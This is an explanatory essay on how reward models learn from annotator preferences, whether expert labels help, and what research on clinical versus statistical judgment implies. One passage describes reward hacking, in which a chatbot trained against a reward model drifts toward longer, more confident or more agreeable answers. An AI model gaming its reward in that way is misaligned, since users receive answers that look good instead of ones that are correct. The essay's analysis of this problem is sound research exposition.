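# Do Expert Annotators Improve Reward Models? What Research on Clinical Judgment Suggests

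## What does a reward model learn from annotators?

A reward model is a program that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers then have it write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the original form of the method, the reward model learns to score answers from people called annotators, who compare pairs of answers and record which is better. These records are called preference data, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces RLHF from game playing and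 robotics in 2017, through text summarisation in 2020, to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022.

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can also usually tell which of two answers is better well before they could write a good one themselves. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a main reason the data works at all.

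### One question, from prompt to training

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The language model produces two answers. Answer A, which is warm and fluent, is that a few days of ibuprofen with food will do no harm. Answer B, which is shorter, is to avoid ibuprofen because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, to use paracetamol instead, and to call the clinic that manages the warfarin.

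An annotator now sees both answers. The task varies by project. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The annotators then picked the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people labelled most pairs. The team averaged the three closest preference scores, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and dropped another 22% where the average was zero. That left 7,118 pairs.

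Most developers then discard the grades and keep only the winner, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 8*. The annotator preferred that answer to just one alternative, and both may be wrong.

The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, and *P* is the probability that an annotator prefers B. If B scores 2.5 and A scores 1.5, the difference is 1, and *P* is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change *P*, because *P* depends only on the difference.

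Training uses the formula to infer scores from the annotators' choices. The penalty for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If B's score is 1 higher than A's, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose B and 1.31 if the annotator chose A. An algorithm goes through the pairs and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the total penalty. If seven annotators in ten choose B, the total is smallest when B leads by ln(7/3), about 0.85, because the formula then gives B a probability of 0.7.

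So the gap between two scores reflects how unevenly the annotators' votes were split. If nine in ten annotators prefer A, the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, the best-fitting scores put it 2.2 points ahead, and the formula has no term for the bleeding. The basic formula also leaves out how strongly each annotator preferred an answer. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each penalty by the recorded strength of preference, from 1 to 3, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons with a known better answer.

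A trained reward model has to score answers that no annotator saw, so it relies on features that were associated with the preferred answers in its training data. Developers would like it to favor features such as a warning about a drug interaction, but mostly not length, tidy formatting, a strong opening or agreement with the user, all of which Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data. Even position on the screen may matter a little. In the Nvidia data, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

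In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If longer answers score higher, answers get longer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is Gehrmann's main reason for wanting more robust reward models. Optimisation can thus turn an annotator's slight preference for confident prose into a strong tendency towards it in the finished chatbot.

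### Who does the judging

For a long time the usual annotator was a crowd annotator, a paid labeller recruited through a platform that doesn't require training in the subject. Larger projects use contractors who work through a vendor (Scale AI, in Nvidia's case) and follow long written instructions. Lambert says a typical small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and that much of the early work is discarded. Many newer teams instead use another language model to choose the better response. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels they use.

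Supplying expert annotators, people with professional training or an advanced degree in the subject of the question, is now a large business. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), the San Francisco company Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 a day each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports far higher top rates, with offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. It also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

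Expert labels are slow to produce as well as expensive. In *ProMedical* (2026), a project on training medical chatbots, ten licensed physicians judged which of two answers was better. Each comparison took about 30 minutes, including a check against a detailed rubric (a list of separate criteria), and a senior physician settled disagreements. At the attorney's rate, each comparison would cost $200.

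The warfarin example shows why developers might pay for experts. A crowd annotator who has never heard of the interaction has to judge the answers mostly by tone, and the dangerous answer sounds better. Meanwhile, programs have been replacing human annotators on questions that need no expert. A program can check a sum, or test whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g as instructed, and developers can build preference pairs from such checks very cheaply. Diagnosis, legal advice and good writing still need human judgment. Developers therefore tend to pay for expertise on questions that have no answer key, where they cannot easily tell whether the expertise helped.

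Some projects use experts' writing without asking experts to choose between answers. *PrivMedChat* (2026) always treats the answer a physician originally gave a patient as the preferred one. A small language model writes the rejected answer, under instructions to play a non-expert, stay general and avoid detailed diagnosis. A reward model can do well on such pairs by detecting specific, doctor-like prose. If the physician made a mistake, the answer containing it is still labeled as preferred.

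### Agreement and correctness

The reliability of labels is easy to confuse with their validity. Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same item agree, whether they come from different judges or from one judge on different days. Validity is how closely the judgments match the criterion, which is the outcome or correct answer one would check them against.

Suppose two annotators each compare two answers to ten questions about drugs, and both always choose the longer answer. They will agree on all ten. If a pharmacist's reference shows that the longer answer was correct in four cases, each annotator is right 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding a third annotator with the same habit would not help, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but does not remove shared ones.

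Low reliability does cap validity, though. When two people disagree about which of two answers is factually correct, one of them is wrong.

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Two of them, A and C, produce this table:

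| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, or 85%. Some of that would happen by luck. A calls 30% of recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal, so if each handed out those labels at random they would both say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and both say "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

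$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced this version. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts that his first example was two clinical psychologists classifying people as schizophrenic, neurotic or brain-damaged.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two physicians screen 100 chatbot answers for danger and each flags five, with only one in common, they agree on 92% of the answers. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

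When annotators choose between two answers in shuffled order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical prompts and were unanimous on 55.2%, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. On average, any two of the physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.40. If every pair had contained one factually better answer, at least one physician would have been wrong in each split vote, so the physicians' average accuracy could not have exceeded 85% and could have been much lower.

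The project took the majority vote as the label, so a two-to-one split became the same training example as a unanimous verdict.

Developers can also raise kappa by removing disagreements from the data. Wang and colleagues' weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after they discarded outlying verdicts and contested pairs. The remaining labels may well be better, but the rise in kappa is weak evidence of that, because removing disagreements would raise it whether or not the remaining verdicts were correct.

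For ratings on a scale, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose one physician rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher colleague rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the answers identically but never give the same answer the same score. The ICC for consistency, which ignores the harshness, is 1.0, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters. Constant harshness does not affect preference data, because it cancels out when the same rater compares two answers.

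*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies a common convention to medical measurements, in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. These bands can mislead because the ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If real differences between answers have a variance of 2 and rating errors have a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.8. If the same raters score answers that are all nearly equal in quality, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.5. Annotators would therefore look less reliable if chatbots improved until their answers were hard to tell apart, even if the annotators had not changed.

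### Fact, standard and taste

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on what the label was supposed to capture. Some labels capture facts, such as whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin. The correct answer doesn't depend on the annotator, and an expert is worth paying because they know it or know where to look it up.

The professional standard, meaning what competent practitioners would accept, determines whether the answer should also tell the patient to call the clinic today or ask about kidney disease first. Experts are the natural people to ask, partly because their practice sets the standard. But one doctor's verdict is only a sample of that standard, and two good doctors in different countries might reasonably differ.

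Some disagreement is a matter of taste. One patient likes the warm tone of answer A and another finds it condescending, and neither is making a mistake. A medical degree gives nobody special authority over which tone patients should like. In other fields, developers do pay for trained taste. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* mentions poets whom Mercor pays $150 an hour to grade poetry. Measuring agreement can't settle whether a poet's preference should count for more than an ordinary reader's. Developers have to decide that based on what the chatbot is for.

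A single choice between A and B doesn't separate these considerations. The physician who picks B may be responding to the bleeding risk, the advice to call the clinic, or the answer's brevity, but the record contains only the choice.

Developers pay for that choice because they trust the expert's overall verdict. Psychologists have had reasons to doubt such verdicts since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence and found that simple statistical rules predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. Meehl's clinicians, like annotators, combined many pieces of information in their heads. But they were forecasting what would happen to people, which most annotators don't do. A pharmacist who rejects answer A, for example, is recalling a known fact. How much of the doubt applies to expert labelling depends on whether labelling is mostly like forecasting or mostly like recall.

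## Have statistical rules predicted better than experts?

Meehl's book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, grew out of lectures from 1947, when psychologists still disagreed about whether statistics had any place in decisions about one person. Gordon Allport, a prominent personality psychologist, thought they had very little. Allport wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his chance depends on the pattern of his own life. Meehl agreed that cases are unique. But according to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), he also thought that a clinician who notices something special about a case is still guessing, and that anyone can count how often such guesses come true.

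### Gathering information and combining it

To make the count fair, Meehl separated gathering information from combining it, and compared only the ways of combining it. A clinician gathers cues, meaning pieces of information about a case, by interviewing a patient, giving a test or reading a file. In holistic judgment, which Meehl called clinical, a person combines the cues in their head into one prediction. In mechanical combination, a fixed rule such as an equation or a points table produces the prediction. Either method can use both test scores and human impressions. A psychologist can form an impression from a page of test scores, and a clerk can enter a nurse's impression that a patient seems "withdrawn" into a formula as a 1 or a 0.

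In a 1941 study that Meehl reviewed, Wittman used a scale of 30 items from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman chose the weights by hand, based on earlier studies. The psychiatric staff discussed the patients at a conference and made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the results for each of five outcomes, from full remission to no improvement. Combining these gives about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the staff, over 343 patients. Many of the scale's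 items were impressions that psychiatrists form in their daily work, so the staff's difficulty seems to have been in combining them.

Most of the comparisons were closer than that. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many were favourable. By Recht's account, 86% of the men whom Burgess's count marked as safe stayed out of trouble, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of the men marked as likely violators, 51% violated parole, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The count did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each measure, and it covered every prisoner, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

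In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it should have counted as a tie.)

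### Psychosis or neurosis

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the best-known single comparison in 1965. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that scores people on several scales, with 50 as the average for the general population. The task was to judge from a patient's scores whether the patient was psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (troubled by something like anxiety or compulsions but still in touch with reality). Meehl had already asked 29 clinicians to do this for 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw only the scores, knew that every patient had one condition or the other, and sorted the profiles into 11 steps from least to most psychotic.

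Goldberg tried a large number of formulas, including complicated ones that clinicians recommended. None did better than this sum of five scales:

$$\text{L} + \text{Pa} + \text{Sc} - \text{Hy} - \text{Pt}$$

L is high in people who describe themselves as implausibly virtuous. Pa measures paranoia, Sc symptoms of schizophrenia, Hy hysterical bodily complaints, and Pt obsessive worry. A patient whose total is 45 or more counts as psychotic. A patient who scores 50 on L, 65 on Pa, 75 on Sc, 65 on Hy and 70 on Pt has a total of 50 + 65 + 75 − 65 − 70 = 55 and counts as psychotic. If the Pt score were 85, the total would be 40 and the patient would count as neurotic.

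Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the rule was 70% accurate, while the clinicians averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%. Diagnosing every patient as neurotic would have been about 53% accurate. Over 861 patients, the rule's lead over the average clinician amounts to about 69 more correct diagnoses.

Ganzach (1998) reports in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* that the correct answers in Goldberg's comparison were the diagnoses that the patients' own clinics had made, mostly from past and present behaviour. For at least 469 of the 861 patients, the clinic had already seen the MMPI scores. Goldberg's result therefore shows only that a sum of five numbers predicted the conclusions of better-informed clinicians more accurately than other clinicians did from the same scores.

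The other is that the 29 clinicians knew something that the rule left out. They gave extra weight to a single very high score among the psychotic scales, correctly, since one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. When Ganzach added this pattern and its neurotic counterpart to the five scales, the formula's correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The gain was small, but it came from studying the experts, and a formula was needed to get the full benefit of the pattern they used.

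### How often experts tied or won

Meehl's book provoked many more studies, and the best way to summarise them is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. The judges included psychologists, doctors, social workers and parole boards, and they predicted such things as diagnoses, violence, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. The formulas ranged from a cut-off on one test to early artificial intelligence. Any procedure counted as mechanical if it always gave the same output for the same input, so a modern reward model would normally qualify.

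Grove and colleagues left out studies in which clinicians and formulas were tested on different people, and some in which clinicians could skip the hard cases. They counted a result as a clear win if the median difference in accuracy within a study was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties. In other analyses of the same studies, the formula was clearly more accurate in as few as 33% of studies, and the clinicians in as many as 16%. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

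Grove had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies where they did had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. In the full analysis, clinicians did relatively worse when the cues included an interview.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, covering 67 studies with 92 effect sizes, mostly from counselling and mental health. Their strictest sample had 48 comparisons. According to Recht, 52% of these favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinicians. The average advantage was 13%, which in a task where people are right about half the time means only roughly 53 correct answers in 100 instead of 47.

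Hiring and university admissions are closer to preference labelling in one respect, since the judge has to say which of several candidates is better. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and later results.

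| What they predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The correlations in the first row can be restated as choices between two candidates. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the formula's correlation of 0.44 means that the candidate with the higher score turns out to be the better worker about 64.5% of the time. For the experts' correlation of 0.28, the figure is 59%. The formula's advantage, which Kuncel and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 50%, amounts to five or six more correct choices per hundred pairs. That matters a lot to a company that hires thousands of people, but both methods still pick the worse worker in more than a third of pairs.

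The near-tie in the last row depends heavily on one study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later results and the formula 0.54. Without that study, the experts' average falls to about 0.38. Kuncel and colleagues also corrected for formulas looking too good on the data used to build them. They report that under the most cautious correction, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five criteria, but experts did not take the lead on any.

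### Training and experience

The studies described so far compare experts with formulas. But a developer choosing between expert and crowd annotators needs to know whether experts judge better than people with less training.

Goldberg had tested this in 1959 with the Bender-Gestalt test, which psychologists used to detect brain damage from patients' copies of simple geometric figures. He gave the same drawings to experienced psychologists, trainees and hospital secretaries with no training in psychology. The secretaries did as well as the psychologists, and all three groups were right between 65% and 70% of the time. This may be because the drawings contained only a little information about brain damage, most of it visible to anyone, so the psychologists had little chance to use their training. Readers sometimes draw the less cautious conclusion that clinical training is worthless.

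Larger reviews find that experience helps slightly. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians making judgments about mental health and psychological matters. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, or almost 13%. Formulas had about the same advantage over clinicians in the 2006 meta-analysis, which came from the same project. If the benefit of experience is trivial, then the benefit of a formula probably is too, at least in this field.

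*Systematic review*, a paper on clinical experience and the quality of health care, concluded that physicians who have practised for longer may be at risk of giving worse care. Only one of the studies it reviewed (2%) found that performance improved with years in practice on every outcome. One possible reason is that doctors who trained decades ago have not kept up with changes in medicine.

But most of this research compares professionals with each other. A psychologist with 20 years of practice has taken much the same courses as one with five, while crowd annotators may have taken none. One of the largest effects in the Spengler data, 1.71 standard deviations, came from a study that compared people with considerable clinical experience to people with none. One study isn't conclusive, but the result fits the idea that most of the improvement comes from the first part of training. If so,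 developers have more reason to require that an annotator be a pharmacist than to require a senior one.

### What clinicians said in reply

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and no study gave the formula more than the clinicians. Clinicians objected to these findings from the start, but they were generally wrong to complain that the studies denied them information they would have in practice. The complaint does have some force in medicine. Dawes and colleagues describe two studies from 1989 in which doctors beat a formula, and in both the doctors had examined the patients while the formula had only recorded data. The doctors may have noticed something during the examinations that wasn't in the data. If so, someone could record it and add it to the formula. A later version of the intensive-care formula in one of those studies did outperform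 doctors at predicting survival.

Meehl gave a famous example of what a formula can miss. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so any sensible person would disregard the 90%. However, experts find such exceptions too often. In a 1968 study, Goldberg told clinicians about a simple rule for MMPI profiles and let them overrule it. Their judgments were less accurate than the rule alone. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen later told people, correctly, that between two candidates for a most valuable player award in baseball, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better at picking the winner than those who knew a lot, apparently because they followed the rule more often.

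Robyn Dawes also looked for exceptions that would justify overriding a statistical rule in real admissions decisions. The psychology department at the University of Oregon decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told the rest of the admissions committee about the rule, then secretly passed them every low-scoring applicant who seemed to have some special strength. None of them noticed, and none of those applicants got a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

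The objection that the studies were artificial applies to Goldberg's contest, since no clinic diagnoses patients from 11 numbers. But other studies used decisions that professionals were already making. In Pennsylvania, researchers followed up prisoners after 743 parole decisions. Interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects, and the board took their advice in all but one case. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with any type of failure that the researchers counted. A formula with three cues (type of offence, previous convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because nobody could observe how prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved. But the board released about 85% of the prisoners, so this can't explain much of the gap.

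Half the studies were ties, and a 10% advantage is modest. Grove and Meehl argue that when the two methods tie, the cheaper one should be used. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. This argument is good if a formula already exists, but it is much weaker for an AI developer who is buying labels to build one.

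Accuracy can also be the wrong measure to compare. A doctor who sends every patient with mild chest pain for tests will miss few heart attacks but raise many false alarms. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concluded that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably came from their different thresholds for calling a patient sick. Which is better then depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. Similarly, a physician annotator who rejects any answer with a hint of danger and a lay annotator who rejects only obvious mistakes may differ more in caution than in skill.

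### Does the result apply to chatbot answers?

Recht accepts the evidence for Meehl's claim but thinks the comparisons were set up to favor statistical prediction. They involved few possible outcomes and data a machine could read, and they judged predictors by their average performance. Recht shows with a short algebraic argument that the best possible predictor under these conditions has to be statistical.

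Take all the prisoners whose files are identical in every recorded respect, and let *q* be the share of them who reoffend. A forecaster who sees only the files has to give them all the same probability, *p*. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), where lower is better. For this group it equals

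$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecast doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero, its minimum, when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate of reoffending. If the rate is 30%, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Yes-or-no predictions work similarly. Predicting that nobody in the group will reoffend is right 70% of the time, while guessing which 30% will, with no other information, is right only 58% of the time. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of score determines which method is best.

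The algebra doesn't quite prove Recht's claim that statistical rules win "almost by definition". It applies only to a forecaster who already knows *q*. Real formulas have to estimate *q* from past cases, and a formula based on 20 patients could easily lose to a good doctor. Burgess and Wittman both did well without calculating the best weights. The algebra didn't guarantee that, so the 136 studies were worth doing.

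Meehl never thought that formulas could replace clinicians everywhere, and he left open-ended questions to clinicians. Answering a patient's question about ibuprofen is a very open-ended task, but an annotator only chooses between answers A and B. The developer has already turned an open-ended problem into one with two outcomes.

A reward model can also read its data directly. In 1954, someone had to code a patient's facial expression by hand before a formula could use it, but a chatbot's answer is already text. The annotator and the reward model are given the same words, which is closer to Meehl's ideal of equal information than most of the original studies came. However, the text may not contain the knowledge needed to judge it. For example, nothing in answer A, the reassuring one, shows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

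Developers also use average success to train and test reward models. A model could do well on this measure and still rank the few answers that might kill someone above safer ones. Developers could correct for this by penalizing dangerous mistakes more heavily, since Recht's argument applies to any scoring rule fixed in advance. But someone, probably an expert, would first have to identify those mistakes.

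Statistical prediction only works if new cases resemble old ones. That was easy to take for granted with parole but is less safe to assume elsewhere. Recht points out that medical risk scores can become ineffective within a few years as patients change. The change can be much quicker with a reward model, because training a language model on its scores changes the answers it is given.

The other condition is a record of actual outcomes. Burgess could find out who had gone back to crime, but for most chatbot answers nobody learns the outcome, so the annotators' choices stand in for it. In Recht's terms, *q* is then the share of annotators who prefer an answer, and the best reward model is the one that most accurately predicts their preferences, including their mistakes. On this measure, no formula could show that the experts were wrong. Goldberg's study partly shared this limitation because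 it treated clinic diagnoses as the correct answers.

So Meehl's result doesn't transfer directly to expert labelling, and part of it supports the experts. The warning that leads a pharmacist to reject answer A is based on studies that counted bleeds among large numbers of patients. In that respect the pharmacist is closer to Burgess with his table than to the prison psychiatrists. The doubts apply to the next step, which calls for the kind of holistic judgment that Meehl's clinicians practised. The pharmacist has to weigh the missing warning against a clear explanation, a kind tone and a good suggestion about paracetamol, and reach a single verdict.

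A formula could in principle weigh the evidence even without outcome data to fit it to. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic with no formula could build one from the pooled opinions of its staff. They expected this formula to do at least as well as the staff, and probably somewhat better.

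## Why can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

Grove and Meehl suggest building a formula from a clinic's own opinions, which psychologists have tried many times and call judgmental bootstrapping. They ask a judge to rate a set of cases, use regression to find the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings, and then use the weighted sum to rate new cases in the judge's place. They don't need to know the right answers. This sounds as if it shouldn't work, because the formula contains nothing the judge didn't know and has probably lost some of what the judge did know. The idea predates Meehl's book; according to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Henry Wallace, a future US vice-president, suggested in 1923 that such a model could show what a corn judge had in mind.

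A model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge because people are inconsistent. A clinician "has his days", as *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) puts it, and may rate the same profile differently when bored, ill or distracted. These variations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make the ratings less accurate. A model that computes a weighted sum of the cues gives the same profile the same rating every time. Whether it is more accurate than the judge depends on how much noise it removes and how much of the judge's knowledge it loses, and psychologists have an equation that separates the two.

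### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing the world through a lens made of cues. Suppose a pharmacist scores 200 chatbot answers about medicines, and a later investigation establishes how accurate each answer really was. The cues are features that anyone could count, such as whether the answer mentions interactions, whether it states a maximum dose, and how long it is. A statistician can fit two weighted sums to these cues, one to predict the true accuracy of the answers and one to predict the pharmacist's scores. The lens model equation connects them:

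$$r_a = G R_s R_e + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

On the left, *r*<sub>a</sub> is the pharmacist's validity, the correlation between the scores and the truth.

*R*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It measures how well the cues predict accuracy, regardless of who is judging. Suppose it is 0.7.

*R*<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the pharmacist's scores and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. Researchers call it consistency, which is slightly misleading because it also falls when a judge consistently uses information that isn't among the cues. Suppose *R*<sub>s</sub> is 0.75.

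*G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it shows whether the pharmacist weights the cues roughly correctly. It would be lower for someone who gave long answers too much credit. Suppose *G* is 0.8.

*C* measures whether answers that are more accurate than their cues suggest also tend to get higher scores from the pharmacist than their cues suggest. It is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums.

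If *C* is 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42. The square roots are 0.66 and 0.71, so the second part adds about 0.05, and the pharmacist's validity is 0.47. The model of the pharmacist has the same *G* and *R*<sub>e</sub>, but it is perfectly consistent, so *R*<sub>s</sub> is 1, the second part is zero, and the model's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the pharmacist would pick the more accurate of two answers about 66% of the time and the model about 69%.

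If *C* is 0.5, the second part adds 0.24 instead. The pharmacist's validity rises to 0.66, or 73% of pairs, while the model's stays at 0.56. The two validities are equal when *C* is about 0.30.

Professor Glotz's broken leg shows what *C* measures. When someone sees the plaster cast and correctly overrules the formula, the prediction and the outcome both depart from their weighted sums in the same direction, and cases like this make *C* positive. But if people keep overruling the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter, their departures are unrelated to the outcome, and *C* stays near zero. Both kinds of departure lower *R*<sub>s</sub>, so a low *R*<sub>s</sub> alone doesn't show whether a judge is insightful or erratic. For the pharmacist, the equivalent of the broken leg might be an answer that mentions interactions and states a maximum dose, but gets the dose wrong by a factor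 of ten.

In most studies *C* has been far below the break-even point. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average *G* was 0.81, *R*<sub>e</sub> 0.79, *R*<sub>s</sub> 0.80 and *C* only 0.05. The judges' average validity was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64.

The average for *C* is probably a bit low, because many laboratory papers didn't report it and Karelaia and Hogarth counted those missing values as zero. *C* was higher in conditions that resemble expert annotation. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as an annotator reading an answer does, and 0.03 when researchers gave them the cue values. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

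### Models of clinicians, students and pathologists

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on MMPI profile ratings from Meehl's 29 clinicians. For each clinician, he fitted a model that weighted the 11 scales to predict their ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the clinician and the model against the diagnoses. The model was more accurate for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and no clinician beat their own model by more than about 0.01.

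The gain was small, however. Average validity rose from 0.28 for the clinicians to 0.31 for their models. In terms of the equation, inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's validity by about 0.07, and knowledge that the model did not capture raised it by between 0.04 and 0.05. Goldberg's simple sum of five scales, which he had chosen knowing the diagnoses, reached 0.44.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling one of them. The average had a validity of 0.35, while a model fitted to that average had a validity of only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual lapses, so the model had little noise left to remove, and it still lost some of the clinicians' insight. A developer who collects many labels for each answer can therefore expect a fitted model's consistency to help less than it would with a single label per answer.

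*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of doctors, teachers, loan officers, students and others, excluding studies in which judges could learn from feedback during the task. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, and its average advantage was 0.07.

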